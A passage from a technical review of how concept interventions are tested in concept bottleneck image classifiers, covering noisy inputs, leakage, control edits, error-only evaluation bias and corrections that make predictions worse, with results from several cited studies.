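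On clean images, MixCEM was about as accurate as the embedding model, with 74.5% against 74.4% on CUB with 22 concepts and 88.7% against 90.1% on AwA2 with 9 concepts. On noisy images, it responded far better to corrections. The largest gains were on AwA2, where Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report improvements of up to about 48% over the embedding model and 41% over IntCEM, the embedding model trained with simulated corrections. They do not state whether these are percentage points or relative gains.

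MixCEM's curves on noisy images stayed near or above the reference line on four of the six tasks. They fell below it on CIFAR-10 and briefly on CelebA, which the researchers attribute to unreliable concept labels. With all concepts corrected on AwA2 with 9 concepts, MixCEM was more accurate than the approximate Bayes classifier. No guess based on the concept values alone could do better than a perfect Bayes classifier, so unless the approximation was poor, MixCEM must have obtained useful information from the noisy images through its residuals.

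Without corrections, noise in 5% of the values in CUB images with 22 concepts still cut accuracy sharply, to 29.7% for MixCEM and 24.1% for the embedding model. Above 10% noise, MixCEM had an advantage only after the tester began correcting concepts.

### Fragile models and indifferent models

These experiments show that bypasses can make corrections fail on corrupted inputs. They are weaker evidence about whether a model uses its concepts. The noise creates the concept errors needed for the test, but it also corrupts the bypass, which can overwhelm the corrected concepts.

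In a hypothetical embedding model, the tanager's lead over the crow is the sum of two contributions. "Red breast" contributes 3 when present and −3 when absent, and the rest of the image contributes 1 on a clean photograph. The lead is then 4 with a red breast and −2 without one, so editing the concept changes the label. If noise changes the contribution from the rest of the image to −6, the lead is −3 with a red breast and −9 without one. Editing the concept still changes the lead by 6, but the model predicts a crow either way.

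A flat curve on noisy inputs could therefore come from a model that ignores its concepts or from one that uses them but has a fragile bypass. A tester could distinguish the two by taking the concept probabilities from the noisy copy of an image and everything else from the clean copy. This would leave plenty of concept errors to correct without damaging the bypass. If corrections restored the label in this test but not on the fully noisy image, a fragile bypass would be the better explanation.

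A plain bottleneck has a different problem, because a strong response under noise is partly guaranteed. At θ = 1 the input contains nothing of the original photograph. If the model passes on hard values and the tester corrects every wrong one, the label predictor receives the true concept values, and the tester could have measured its accuracy on those without any photographs. With soft values the match is only approximate, because De Santis and colleagues leave concepts that were predicted correctly by chance at the encoder's original values.

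Measuring gains on noisy images can make almost any model look more intervenable. On CUB, correcting every concept raised the plain model's accuracy by 27 points on clean images and by 84 points on noisy ones. The model and the final accuracy were the same, so the whole difference comes from the lower starting accuracy on noisy images. Even the post-hoc model with a poisoned bypass gained more on noisy images (46 points) than on clean ones (16 points).

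The accuracy after all corrections is a better basis for comparison. If the corrections fix everything the label predictor receives, this accuracy must be the same for clean and noisy images. If it differs, information from the image is still reaching the label predictor, and the size of the gap shows how much the noise that gets through affects accuracy. The 38-point gap for the post-hoc model with a bypass is direct evidence of this, and it does not depend on where the curve started.

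### Shifts under which people can still read the concepts

In all these experiments, the simulated expert takes the concept values from the dataset, not from the corrupted input. At θ = 1 it can still report whether the bird had a red breast, although a person would see only static. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues acknowledge that if a shift makes a concept unreadable, an expert cannot correct it, and MixCEM may be unable to block all of the poisoned information.

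Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou also corrected a plain model's concepts on corrupted bird images. They suggest considering the expert's confidence when choosing which concepts to correct, and they estimate it from the visibility ratings that CUB's annotators gave each attribute, from "not visible" to "definitely visible". The annotators rated the clean photographs, so a test under heavy noise would need new ratings.

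The most informative noise levels are those at which the encoder fails but a person does not. Defenders of the method can reply that such conditions are common in practice. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues give the example of a noisy X-ray that a doctor can still interpret. A model that does not respond to the doctor's corrections in that case is of little use, whatever the reason. If a developer wants to know whether experts can rescue a model in deployment, the test should include low initial accuracy, and sensitivity to noise and unresponsiveness to corrections count equally as failures.

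This reply holds only if the tested shifts resemble real ones. De Santis and colleagues tested only random noise and say that other kinds of shift need further experiments. They also point out that V-CEM cannot detect when an input is unlike its training data, and that detecting this could help an expert decide when to intervene.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested a wider range of shifts. They blurred, rotated and rescaled images, and reduced some to a quarter of their size. On the reduced images, MixCEM with all concepts corrected was up to about 20 percentage points more accurate than the embedding model and IntCEM. They also trained models to judge whether the sum of eleven handwritten digits passed a threshold, with only five of the digits as concepts, and tested them on photographs of house numbers. With all five concepts corrected, MixCEM's AUROC was about 31 points higher than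 the embedding model's, 7 higher than IntCEM's and 3 higher than ProbCBM's. The 31-point gap probably exaggerates the benefit, since the researchers had trouble getting the embedding model to learn the task at all.

TravelingBirds changes only the background, so the concepts stay readable. On a version with an incomplete concept set, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that MixCEM was the most accurate model on the new backgrounds, with or without corrections. With all concepts corrected, it beat IntCEM by more than 10 points. On both this version and the full one, only MixCEM and IntCEM stayed above the reference line throughout.

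With the full concept set and no corrections, however, ProbCBM, the plain bottleneck and the hybrid model did better than MixCEM on the new backgrounds. The researchers suggest that fixed concept representations, such as those in ProbCBM and the plain model, keep background information from reaching the label predictor. This does not explain the hybrid's result, since its unlabelled channels could also carry that information. MixCEM's gate may also help less here than under noise, because a sharp photograph of a cuckoo in a coffee shop might not lower the encoder's confidence about the bird.

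## Testing on ordinary data with wrong values, selected errors and controls

Noise gives a tester more concept errors to correct, but it also damages any bypass, so a weak response is hard to interpret. Leaving the photograph unaltered avoids that damage. Researchers have instead set concepts to false values, corrected concepts only on images that the model gets wrong, and picked the edits most likely to change the label. These choices can make a model look more responsive than it is, so some of the experiments below include control edits.

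### Setting concepts to false values

Researchers can set concepts to wrong values on any clean photograph, even when the encoder has made no mistake to correct. These edits should make a model less accurate if it depends on its concepts.

*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* compares the accuracy gained from true values with the accuracy lost to false ones. It tests a plain bottleneck, a concept embedding model and LDCBM, which adds a training penalty to the plain bottleneck. The penalty encourages the encoder's filters, units that each respond to some visual pattern, to form groups that are active on the same images. A concept supported by one coherent group of filters should be less mixed up with other information. An integrity score from 0 to 1 measures how far a model achieves this. On the bird data, LDCBM scored 0.62, the plain model 0.50 and the embedding model 0.36.

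When the researchers set bird concepts to their true values, LDCBM gained almost as much accuracy as the plain model, and the embedding model gained less. When they set every concept to a false value, LDCBM lost more accuracy than the embedding model. The pattern was similar on the animal and face datasets. Each curve comes from a single training run, so small differences between the models could be due to chance.

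The paper argues that the larger response in both directions is consistent with less information bypassing the concepts. It calls the result responsiveness and warns against treating it as a direct measurement of leakage. The warning is justified because, in a plain model, the edit overwrites the same numbers that carry the leaked information. If a model tells tanagers from grosbeaks by the exact value of "red breast", as in the earlier example, setting that value to 0 supplies a false value and also erases the leaked difference. Both lower accuracy, so a leaky model can lose as much accuracy as a clean one.

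The results are also weak support for the integrity score. LDCBM has no bypass and the embedding model does, so one would expect LDCBM to respond more regardless of its filters. The plain model is a fairer comparison, and it gained slightly more from corrections than LDCBM despite having a lower integrity score on all three datasets. The experiment is better evidence that wrong-value edits can distinguish designs with a bypass from designs without one.

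A large loss of accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how much the model would lose under other edits. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* reports results for a related edit, setting a few concepts to zero. Its model, MM-CBM, describes both the image and each candidate class by concept values, multiplies the two descriptions concept by concept, and scores the class by the five largest products. The model was 81.7% accurate on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. Removing the three concepts that contributed most to each prediction cut accuracy to 12.9%, but removing three at random from those that contributed anything still cut it to 47.8%. Random removal therefore lost more than a third of the model's correct predictions. The evidence that the model relies on particular concepts is the further 35 points lost when the top three were removed instead.

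Accuracy losses also stop being informative once they are large. If every concept is set to a wrong value, a plain model's accuracy will be close to zero whether its label predictor uses ten concepts or a hundred. The tester learns more about which concepts matter by changing one concept or one group at a time.

### Testing only the images a model gets wrong

Another way to get more changed predictions is to test only misclassified images. Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues (2025), in *LogicCBMs*, did this with a model that combines concepts through logic gates before predicting the label. For example, a gate might output a high value when a bird has either a grey primary colour or an olive belly, but not both. For each misclassified bird photograph, they set 4, 8 or 10 randomly chosen concepts to their true values, then measured the share of these photographs that the model classified correctly.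 These interventions corrected a larger share of errors in their model than in the models they compared it with.

A gate has no labelled value of its own, so the researchers computed its correct output from the true values of its two concepts. They counted each corrected gate as two corrected concepts, but correcting a gate can fix less. The bird model's 250 gates have two inputs each, and only 312 concepts fill those 500 inputs, so some concepts feed into several gates. Correcting one gate leaves a shared concept wrong in the others, whereas correcting a concept in a plain model fixes it everywhere.

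Restricting the test to errors inflates the result because an edit can fix a wrong prediction or leave it wrong, but can't make accuracy worse. The test misses any damage the same edits would do to correct predictions. The ImageNet results for MM-CBM show how misleading this can be, because the researchers made the same edits on all 50,000 validation images. Their main edit adds an offset to the concepts labelled as present, and they varied its size. The full offset is the 90th percentile of the model's positive concept values.

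| Edit | Errors repaired | Correct predictions spoiled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 81.7% |
| Add half the offset | 41.1% | 2.7% | 87.1% |
| Add the full offset | 51.1% | 7.8% | 84.7% |
| Add twice the offset | 52.8% | 17.3% | 77.3% |
| Set concepts not labelled present to zero | 27.0% | 44.0% | 50.7% |
| Replace all values with 0 or 1 | 45.7% | 49.8% | 49.4% |

Doubling the offset repairs the most errors, so a tester who looked only at errors would choose it. Over the whole test set, however, it leaves the model less accurate than no edit. Replacing all values with 0 or 1 also repairs more errors than the best edit overall, but it makes half of the correct predictions wrong. The researchers attribute this partly to distribution shift, since a list of zeros and ones is very different from the values the model normally produces. They also note that the automatic labels miss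 many concepts that are present, and the replacement treats those as absent.

Even for a sensible edit, the repair rate is a poor measure of overall value. Adding half the offset repaired 41.1% of the ImageNet errors but raised accuracy by only 5.3 points, mostly because fewer than one image in five was misclassified before the edit. Gains on classes selected for having the most errors can also be much larger than the overall gain. If 20 of 200 equally common classes each gain 13 points and the rest do not change, accuracy over the whole test set rises by only 1.3 points.

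With only two classes, any wrong prediction that changes becomes correct, so an edit that flipped predictions at random half the time would correct half the errors. It would also make half of the correct predictions wrong, which a test on errors alone would not detect.

A single repaired example can mislead in the same way. MM-CBM often classified barber chairs as barbershops because the concept "a customer" counted more towards "barbershop". When the researchers gave the concept the same value for both classes, they repaired five predictions in a sample of 100 images but introduced two new errors. Someone who saw only the repaired photographs would not know about the new errors.

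Two models can also repair the same share of their errors but gain different amounts of accuracy. Vemuri and colleagues report an accuracy of 81.1% on the birds for their model and 75.2% for the ordinary bottleneck. If each model repaired half of its errors, their error-only scores would be equal, but the ordinary bottleneck would gain 12.4 points of accuracy and Vemuri and colleagues' model 9.5.

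Their second measure selects even more strongly. For each image, they find the concept whose weights differ most between the predicted class and the true class, set it to its true value, and record the rise in the probability of the true class:

concept correction gain = average rise in that probability, over the images that the edit repairs

On the birds, their model scored 0.52 and the ordinary bottleneck 0.21. The score leaves out images the model still misclassifies after the intervention. A model that repaired one error in a thousand and raised the probability by 0.6 would score higher than one that repaired half of its errors and raised it by 0.4. The score measures only how much successful repairs raise the probability, so papers must also report the share of errors repaired. The choice of concept also depends on the true class, which a user asking for a prediction would not know.

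Error-only tests are still useful in practice when something other than the true label shows that a prediction is wrong, such as a second test that contradicts it. But users ordinarily don't know which predictions are wrong, so they will sometimes correct concepts for images that the model had already classified correctly.

### Choosing edits by how likely they are to change the label

A tester can instead choose images and concepts from the model's own outputs, without knowing which labels are wrong. Skirzyński and colleagues do this with a formula for responsiveness. It applies to one image and one set S of concepts, whereas responsiveness in the earlier sections was a summary over a whole test set:

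resp(S) = sum, over every possible set of answers, of (probability of those answers × 1 if they change the label, 0 if they do not)

The probability of each set of answers comes from the encoder. If the encoder gives "red breast" 0.83, the formula uses that value as the probability that a person checking the photograph would answer yes. The tester looks for the set of concepts with the highest responsiveness, up to a maximum set size, and edits the image only if that responsiveness exceeds 0.2.

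For example, the toy classifier's scores are consistent with weights of 2, 2 and 2 and a constant of −2 for the grosbeak, and weights of 2, −2 and −2 and a constant of 2 for the summer tanager. With concept values of 0.83, 0.91 and 0.12, it predicts a scarlet tanager. Setting "red breast" to 1 keeps that label and setting it to 0 changes it to a crow, so the concept's responsiveness is 0.17. "Black wings" has a responsiveness of 0.09, because only setting it to 0 would change the label, and "white belly" has 0.12, because only setting it to 1 would. A tester who may check one concept therefore does not intervene on this image.

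The result is different for two concepts, "red breast" and "white belly". The label stays the same only if the answer is "yes" for "red breast" and "no" for "white belly", which has a probability of 0.83 × 0.88, or 73%. The other three combinations change the label, so the pair's responsiveness is 0.27, and the tester checks both concepts.

Unlike the earlier score, this formula counts only changed labels. A user with limited time can therefore sensibly use it to skip images whose label would stay the same under any plausible answer.

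When used to test the model, selecting concepts by responsiveness can miss the encoder's confident errors. Suppose the encoder gives a tanager's red breast a value of 0.1 and the model predicts a crow. Correcting that concept would fix the prediction, but its responsiveness is only 0.1 because the formula gives "yes" a low probability. No other single concept exceeds 0.2, so the tester never edits the image.

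The formula also selects different numbers of images for different models. On robot pictures with automatically generated concepts, it selected only about 5% of the robots for the concept embedding model. Accuracy over the whole test set barely changed, largely because the tester edited so few images. When a language model had written the concepts, for example, accuracy fell by 0.2 points over all robots and by 3.7 points on the edited ones. Comparisons of models under this policy should report the accuracy change on all images, the change on edited images, and the share of images selected.

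### Failures under a known labelling rule

Another advantage of the robot pictures is that the researchers wrote the rule that determines each robot's type. In the main version, a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears each add 6 points towards one of the two types. Pointy feet add 8, knees subtract 3 and elbows subtract 2. A final random step makes a few labels noisy, but a model given every feature would still be right 99% of the time. On real data, a failed correction could be due to a wrong concept label, a missing concept or an unresponsive label predictor, but with the robot pictures the tester can find out which.

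In one experiment, the researchers replaced "pointy feet", a concept that the rule needs, with six concepts for the specific foot shapes that appeared in training, while 40% of the test robots had other foot shapes. With every concept corrected, the plain model classified 92% of the robots with familiar feet correctly, but only 77% of those with unfamiliar feet. With the original "pointy feet" concept, the figures were 93% and 91%. The lower accuracy on unfamiliar feet therefore comes from the concept set, not from a label predictor that does not use its inputs.

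Skirzyński and colleagues trained a small classifier on the embedding model's concept vectors to check whether the model could have learned foot shape from them. The classifier recognized pointy feet with about 99% accuracy or better when it was trained on some robots with unfamiliar feet and tested on others. Its accuracy on unfamiliar feet was only 30% to 90%, depending on the training run, when it was trained on robots with familiar feet. The vectors contained the information, but in a form that a label predictor trained on familiar feet could not use reliably.

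A second experiment made a plain model ignore a concept that the rule uses. The pictures are so small that the encoder can only guess whether a robot has knees. The researchers forced the weight of "has knees" to zero, a constraint that a developer might add because both types can have knees. This made the model more accurate before corrections, because it no longer relied on guesses. But correcting every concept then raised its accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the unconstrained model, which ended up more accurate. Testers could therefore use corrections to detect the flaw that the researchers had deliberately introduced, but if they compared only accuracy without corrections, they would choose the flawed model.

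The same concept, knees, explains why two equally accurate sources of corrections gave different results. A simulated expert and a language model each answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly. After at most one correction per robot, the plain model was 88.6% accurate with the expert's answers and 83.9% with the language model's. The language model was right about knees only half the time, and knees needed correcting most often. When the researchers swapped only the answers about knees, accuracy was 88.5% with the language model's corrections and 84.0% with the expert's. Everything else in the test stayed fixed, so the swap shows that the knee answers caused the difference.

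These results show which mechanisms can make a test fail, but not how common they are in real applications. The rule is a simple sum, every picture is a drawing, and the researchers warn that the absolute accuracies may overestimate performance on real data.

### Control edits

Some predictions change because of the edit itself and would change whatever value was inserted. Skirzyński and colleagues check for this by repeating each edit on the same robots and concepts, but inserting the model's original answer rounded to 0 or 1. This edit supplies no new fact, so any change in accuracy must come from the replacement itself.

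The table shows the change in accuracy on the edited robots, in percentage points, averaged over tests that corrected up to one, up to three, and all concepts. The first three rows use the concepts from the labelling rule. The last three use concepts labelled automatically by CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

| Concepts | Model | Model's own answers | Dataset's labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
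| From the rule | Plain bottleneck | 0.0 | +25.4 | 25.4 |
| From the rule | Concept embedding model | −16.4 | +18.0 | 34.4 |
| From the rule | ProbCBM | −15.3 | +3.2 | 18.5 |
| Labelled by CLIP | Plain bottleneck | −11.3 | −14.7 | −3.4 |
| Labelled by CLIP | Concept embedding model | −3.6 | −1.0 | 2.6 |
| Labelled by CLIP | ProbCBM | −13.8 | −9.7 | 4.1 |

ProbCBM responded considerably to correct values of the rule's concepts, although its net gain was only 3.2 points. The control shows that replacing its vectors lowered its score by 15.3 points, and the correct values more than made up for this loss. The embedding model also responded more than its gain suggests. However, the policy selected different robots for each model, so differences within a row are more reliable than differences between rows.

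With CLIP's labels, the plain model lost accuracy whether the tester supplied the dataset's labels or, as a control, the model's own answers. Without the control, a tester might have blamed the labels for the loss. This version of the plain model passes unbounded scores to the label predictor, and Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that the predictor relied on information leaked through the scores' exact values, which any replacement destroys.

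*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* uses a different control, which randomly reassigns the labels among the concepts. An image labelled with "red breast" might get a higher value for "webbed feet" instead, but the number of raised concepts per image stays the same. If the gain came merely from raising some values, the shuffled edit should do as well as the real one.

| Dataset | No edit | Real labels | Shuffled labels | Real minus shuffled |
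|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.7% | 87.1% | 81.1% | 6.0 points |
| CUB | 76.5% | 83.2% | 53.5% | 29.6 points |

The real labels did better than the shuffled ones on both datasets, by 5.7 to 6.2 points on ImageNet and 28.5 to 30.8 points on CUB (95% confidence intervals). Shuffled edits barely changed accuracy on ImageNet, so most of that gap is the benefit of the real edits, whereas most of the gap on CUB is the harm done by the shuffled edits. One plausible explanation is that the ImageNet model has 4,751 concepts, so a random one is usually irrelevant to the likely classes, while the CUB model has 370 concepts that all describe birds. The gaps therefore show that the names of the concepts matter, but the CUB gap overstates how much the real edits help.

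The shuffling control also does not show whether the edits describe the photograph or give away its class, because shuffling removes both kinds of information. An object detector labelled each training image, looking only for concepts that a language model had listed for the image's true class. If the test labels were made the same way, every concept labelled as present is on the true class's list, and raising its value gives the model a hint about the answer.

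Another result in the paper suggests that the hint could have a large effect on accuracy. Removing every concept that was not on the list for the image's class raised ImageNet accuracy from 81.9% to 86.5%. This gain was nearly as large as the best edit's, and the only information it used about the photograph was its class. A stricter control would raise the values of concepts that are on the true class's list but absent from the photograph. If this helped as much as the real edit, the gain would come mainly from the class list.

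Editing an ordinary network through a probe, as Laguna and colleagues did, requires a control on the internal representation. In the earlier illustration, the edit moved the representation by about 1.34, so the control would move it equally far in a random direction. If the label changed just as often under the control, the edit would be no evidence that the network uses the concept. In a large network, an edit can easily pass this test, because a random direction among hundreds is unlikely to affect the label. A stricter control moves the representation equally far in the direction of an unrelated concept.

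### Edited combinations without a true label

Unrealistic combinations of concept values are a problem for any edit, and they also make wrong-value edits hard to score. Scoring is easier when the edited values describe another real species. In the toy table, changing any single value of the scarlet tanager does this. For example, setting "red breast" to 0 makes its values match the crow's. A test that marks "crow" as an error because the photograph shows a tanager penalizes the model for using the concepts correctly. It would be better to check whether the model predicts the species that the edited values describe.

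For the crow, that check is often impossible. Setting "black wings" to 0 gives a bird with no red breast, no black wings and no white belly, which matches nothing in the table. With the weights above, the toy model gives the crow and the summer tanager about 46% each. The tester can record whether the label changed, but there is no correct label to compare it with. Shuffling concept values, or setting every concept of a real bird to a false value, creates the same problem on a larger scale. Part of the drop in accuracy from shuffled edits on CUB may come from implausible descriptions, which the real labels mostly avoid.

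One remedy is to use pairs of classes that differ in only a few concepts and to edit only those. The scarlet tanager and the rose-breasted grosbeak differ only in "white belly", so editing that concept turns one species' description into the other's, and the correct label is known. This limits the test to concepts that separate similar classes. If a dataset's labels follow a rule, the rule also gives labels for other combinations of concepts, including some that cannot occur.

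In the second dataset of Skirzyński and colleagues, the task is to predict whether a completed Sudoku board is valid. The dataset has 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and a board is valid only if all 27 contain every digit exactly once. An invalid board always breaks at least two of these constraints, so setting one concept to false on a valid board describes a board that cannot exist, although the rule still labels it invalid. Boards with exactly two broken constraints do exist, so they give a cleaner test. Even with the true value of every concept, the plain model's label predictor gave these boards an average probability of 0.89 of being valid. The rule makes them invalid, and the label predictor is the source of the error because the concept values were correct and the combinations occur in real boards.

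## What a passed or failed test shows about the model

Researchers use concept interventions to support claims about how a model reaches its predictions, but either a pass or a fail can lead to the wrong conclusion. Espinosa Zarlenga describes the test as a way to distinguish a model that bases its label on the concepts from one whose concept values are a separate output with no influence on the label. On this view, a model that improves when its concepts are corrected reasons through them, and a model that ignores the corrections does not.

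A model that uses its concepts can still show no response to intervention. The encoder may have made few errors, the concepts may have little to do with the label, or noise in a bypass may outweigh the corrections, as in leakage poisoning. The tester may also correct too few concepts. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) corrected up to seven facial attributes in models that predict whether a person is smiling. One model, which arranges its concepts in a causal graph, hardly changed over the first few corrections and improved only after more than five, so a tester who stopped at three would have concluded that the model did not use its concepts.

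The result also depends on the concept set. Espinosa Zarlenga tested several leaky models on the bird data with only 22 concepts. A hybrid with many unlabelled channels, a jointly trained plain model that passes on logits, and a concept embedding model trained without random corrections all had nearly flat intervention curves. With the complete set of concepts, such models sometimes still responded to interventions. A failed test therefore reflects the combination of design, training method and concept set.

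### The case that leakage undermines corrections

Almudévar and colleagues argue that leakage undermines the assumption that editing one concept changes only one fact. If the number for "red breast" also carries information about the belly, setting it to 1 changes what the label predictor receives about both, so the tester cannot attribute a changed label to the breast alone. Ordinary training allows this leakage because the concept loss does not penalize extra information.

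One study measured this leakage on MPI3D, a dataset of pictures that vary in a few known factors. It withheld one factor that helps predict the label and measured how much of the uncertainty about that factor the concept representations remove, beyond what the true concepts remove. The figure was 28.1% for a plain bottleneck, 43.2% for a concept embedding model and 35.0% for an ordinary network. The plain bottleneck's representations also removed 7.4% of the uncertainty about a factor irrelevant to the label, so leakage can occur even when it does not help the prediction.

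The proposed remedy is to penalise anything in a representation that its concept does not explain. For a yes-or-no concept, training pulls the number that represents it towards 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no", regardless of what else is in the picture. On MPI3D, the strictest version removed all the measured leakage, but accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. Most of the plain model's accuracy on MPI3D had depended on information outside the concepts. On the bird data, a mild penalty did not reduce accuracy (78.3%, against 77.6% for the plain model), while the strictest lowered it by about 4 points.

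Models with a mild or medium penalty gained the most from corrections, whereas the plain model could get worse. On the animal data, where every model leaked little, all of them responded about equally well. This fits the claim that leakage causes the harm. But the penalty also changes the number a correction inserts, which is the target value used in training for the penalized models and a percentile of past logits for the plain model. Part of the improvement may come from a better choice of number.

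### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that removing leakage makes models impractical. If the concepts do not determine the label, any further accuracy has to come from information outside them. He argues that this information need not interfere with corrections, as long as an edit leaves it intact and the label predictor still uses the part the edit replaces.

He calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. Each concept's representation must split into a part that an edit replaces and a residual part that it leaves alone. With R for all the residual parts together, the first condition is sufficiency:

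I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

The residual must contain all the information about the label that the true concepts leave out. In the toy classifier without "white belly", the residual would have to distinguish a tanager from a grosbeak.

The second condition, localisation, applies to each concept i:

I(Y; edited part of i | residual of i, other representations) ≈ I(Y; true value of i | other true concepts)

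Localisation requires the part that an edit replaces to add as much information about the label as the true concept would. If an unlabelled channel already encodes how red the breast is, the number for "red breast" adds almost no further information about the label, and localisation fails.

To encourage benign leakage, he adds a term to training that measures how well the model predicts once every concept is correct:

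full-correction loss = average of L( f(all concepts set to their true values, residual), y )

Under idealized assumptions, minimizing this loss is equivalent to making the residual as informative as sufficiency requires. Computing it takes only one more run of the label predictor, and it increased the training time of a concept embedding model by about 10%. Giving the loss a very large weight amounts to independent training. Random corrections during training have a similar but weaker effect.

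When trained with a heavy weight on the full-correction loss, all three models with flat curves began to improve with corrections. The most striking case is the hybrid, which has 500 unlabelled channels alongside its 22 concepts. It started at 73.3% accuracy, against 47.6% for the independently trained plain model, which leaks very little. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well, with an AUROC of 93.7% for the hybrid and 93.9% for the plain model. After several corrections, the hybrid was more accurate than the plain model was with every concept corrected.

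Espinosa Zarlenga then asked whether the hybrid uses the concepts in the same way as the plain model. Both have linear label predictors, so he counted how many of the five largest weights for each species the two models shared. On average, they shared 4.31. Two plain models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45, and a hybrid trained without the full-correction loss shared only 2.01 with the plain model. There would be almost no overlap by chance, since the hybrid's five could come from any of 522 inputs.

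The overlap is good evidence that the loss makes the label predictor give the named concepts large weights, but weaker evidence that predictions depend mainly on those concepts. A weight's influence depends on the size of the value it multiplies, and 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones. The hybrid's 26-point lead over the plain model must come largely from information outside the concepts, which someone who reads only the 22 concept values cannot see. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial, but points out that a non-leaky model with the same concepts explains no more and predicts far worse.

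The two positions conflict less than they appear to. In the plain models of Almudévar and colleagues, a correction destroys the leaked information because it overwrites the number containing that information. Leakage can be benign only if the leaked information is somewhere the correction does not change. The hybrid shows that a leaky model can respond well to corrections, so leakage alone does not determine whether they will work. However, these tests used inputs like the training data, and a residual that survives every correction can still do damage when the input is corrupted.

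### Passing a test that was part of the training

The full-correction loss rewards a model for doing well on the test but doesn't directly require localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that localisation arises because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. The true value of "red breast" always appears in the same place during the simulated corrections, so it should be easier for the label predictor to use it there than for the encoder to store a second copy elsewhere.

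He tested the strength of this effect on an ordinary network for the 22-concept bird task. He assigned each concept to one unit in the network's second-to-last layer and overwrote those units with the true concept values to compute the full-correction loss. Although no concept loss trained the units' own outputs to match the labels, and the network had hundreds of other units it could use, its accuracy still rose as he corrected concepts. The units had also begun to predict their assigned concepts, with a mean AUROC of 80.8%, where chance is 50%.

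This supports his explanation, since training the label predictor to use true values made the encoder represent the concepts more closely. But it also shows that a network can pass the test with fairly poor concept estimates. On an unedited photograph, the unit for "red breast" tracks red breasts only loosely. Although overwriting the unit improves the prediction, anyone who used its original value to explain why the network chose a species would often be wrong.

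A more flexible label predictor could in principle respond as intended to every correction without using the concepts in any ordinary prediction. This would happen if it used a concept only when the value was exactly 0 or 1 and ignored soft values such as 0.83. A linear label predictor like the hybrid's cannot do this, because it applies the same weight to every value. For label predictors with several layers, a tester can guard against it by inserting values that the encoder produced for other photographs, such as 0.12 from a bird without a red breast. The label predictor could not then identify an edit by its value alone.

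If a model was trained on corrections, a pass shows that it makes good use of that kind of correction, which is what a doctor who wants to fix a wrong finding needs. A pass is weaker evidence about how the model predicts when nobody intervenes. Edits that weren't used in training are a better test of that.

### Corrections that make predictions worse

The full-correction loss checks predictions only when every concept is right, but a user with 50 concepts to check will usually correct a few. Verghese and colleagues therefore define the harm from correcting any particular set S of concepts:

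η(S) = average loss after correcting S − average loss before any correction

A positive η(S) means that true information made the predictions worse on average. This is called endpoint harm when S contains every concept and partial harm otherwise.

They prove that a model can come arbitrarily close to meeting both conditions for benign leakage and still suffer unlimited harm from corrections. A small medical example illustrates the idea behind the proof. Suppose a knee's severity score is 1 point for bone spurs plus 3 points for a narrowed joint, and only bone spurs are a labelled concept. A hybrid model has one unlabelled channel, which is 0 if the encoder's bone-spur value matches the true state of the joint (both yes or both no) and 1 otherwise. The label predictor computes whether the joint is narrow by comparing the channel with the bone-spur value.

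One patient has bone spurs and a normal joint, so the true severity is 1. The encoder misses the bone spurs.

| | Bone-spur value | Channel | Joint, as inferred | Predicted severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 0 | 0 | Normal | 0 |
| After the correction | 1 | 0 | Narrow | 4 |

Before the correction, the prediction is off by 1 point. The channel's 0 correctly indicates a normal joint, but only when combined with the encoder's wrong bone-spur value. The correction fixes that value and leaves the channel unchanged, so the two together now indicate a narrow joint to the label predictor, and the prediction is off by 3 points.

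If the encoder misjudges bone spurs in 5% of knees, the corrections raise the average squared error from 0.05 to 0.45, so η is 0.40. Giving the narrowed joint more points can make the harm arbitrarily large. But the share of knees with exactly the right score stays at 95%. The theorem is therefore about the size of the loss, and unlimited harm of this kind requires an unbounded loss. The example also depends on how the channel stores its information. If it recorded only whether the joint was narrow, sufficiency would hold exactly and every correction would help.

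To discourage harmful steps during training, Verghese and colleagues add a second term. They pick a random set of concepts to correct, correct one more, and penalize any increase in the loss:

monotonic loss = average of max(0, loss after correcting one more concept − loss before correcting it)

This term changes only the label predictor and the unlabelled channels, so it cannot make corrections look safer by moving the concept predictions away from the labels.

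They tested it on the bird data with 80 sets of 50 concepts. For each set they trained three hybrid models: one with neither the full-correction loss nor the monotonic loss, one with only the full-correction loss, and one with both. They then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Without either loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average prediction loss by 0.0198. With the full-correction loss, the average fell by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the orders passed through at least one harmful state. Adding the monotonic loss reduced that share to 51.4%. All three models classified about 78% of the birds correctly before any correction. Corrections did more harm when the concept set left more of the species information unexplained.

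The figure of 91.2% is less alarming than it sounds, because any rise in the average loss above 0.00000001 counts as harm and each order passes through 49 partly corrected states. In the models with only the full-correction loss, the worst state found in any order raised the loss by 0.0054 on average, equivalent to lowering a true species' probability from 60% to about 59.7%. With the monotonic loss, the worst state raised the loss by only 0.0004. These are averages over the test photographs, so individual predictions could have changed much more.

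Low harm is also not evidence that a model uses its concepts, because a model that ignored them would have a monotonic loss of exactly zero. On the bird data, correcting all 50 concepts improved the average loss by only 0.0019 after training with the full-correction loss, so the model may make little use of them. One likely reason for the small gain is that Verghese and colleagues used CUB's annotations of individual photographs, which are noisier than the species-level labels of most bird experiments and do not reveal the species. To be usefully intervenable, a model should both avoid harm and improve clearly when the corrected concepts matter.

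### Random corrections in a brain-tumour model

Random partial corrections did much more damage in *TRACE*, the brain-tumour model. It compares two scans of a patient with glioblastoma, an aggressive tumour, and chooses among four categories, from complete response to progression. Nearly two-thirds of the 361 pairs of scans showed progression, so the researchers scored the model by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare and common categories equal weight.

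Without corrections, the model scored 0.477. Its average score over one to eight corrections was 0.392 when the researchers chose the concepts at random and 0.576 when they corrected the most helpful ones first. The second figure is optimistic because they ranked the concepts by how much correcting each one had improved the score on the same test patients, and a doctor would not have that ranking.

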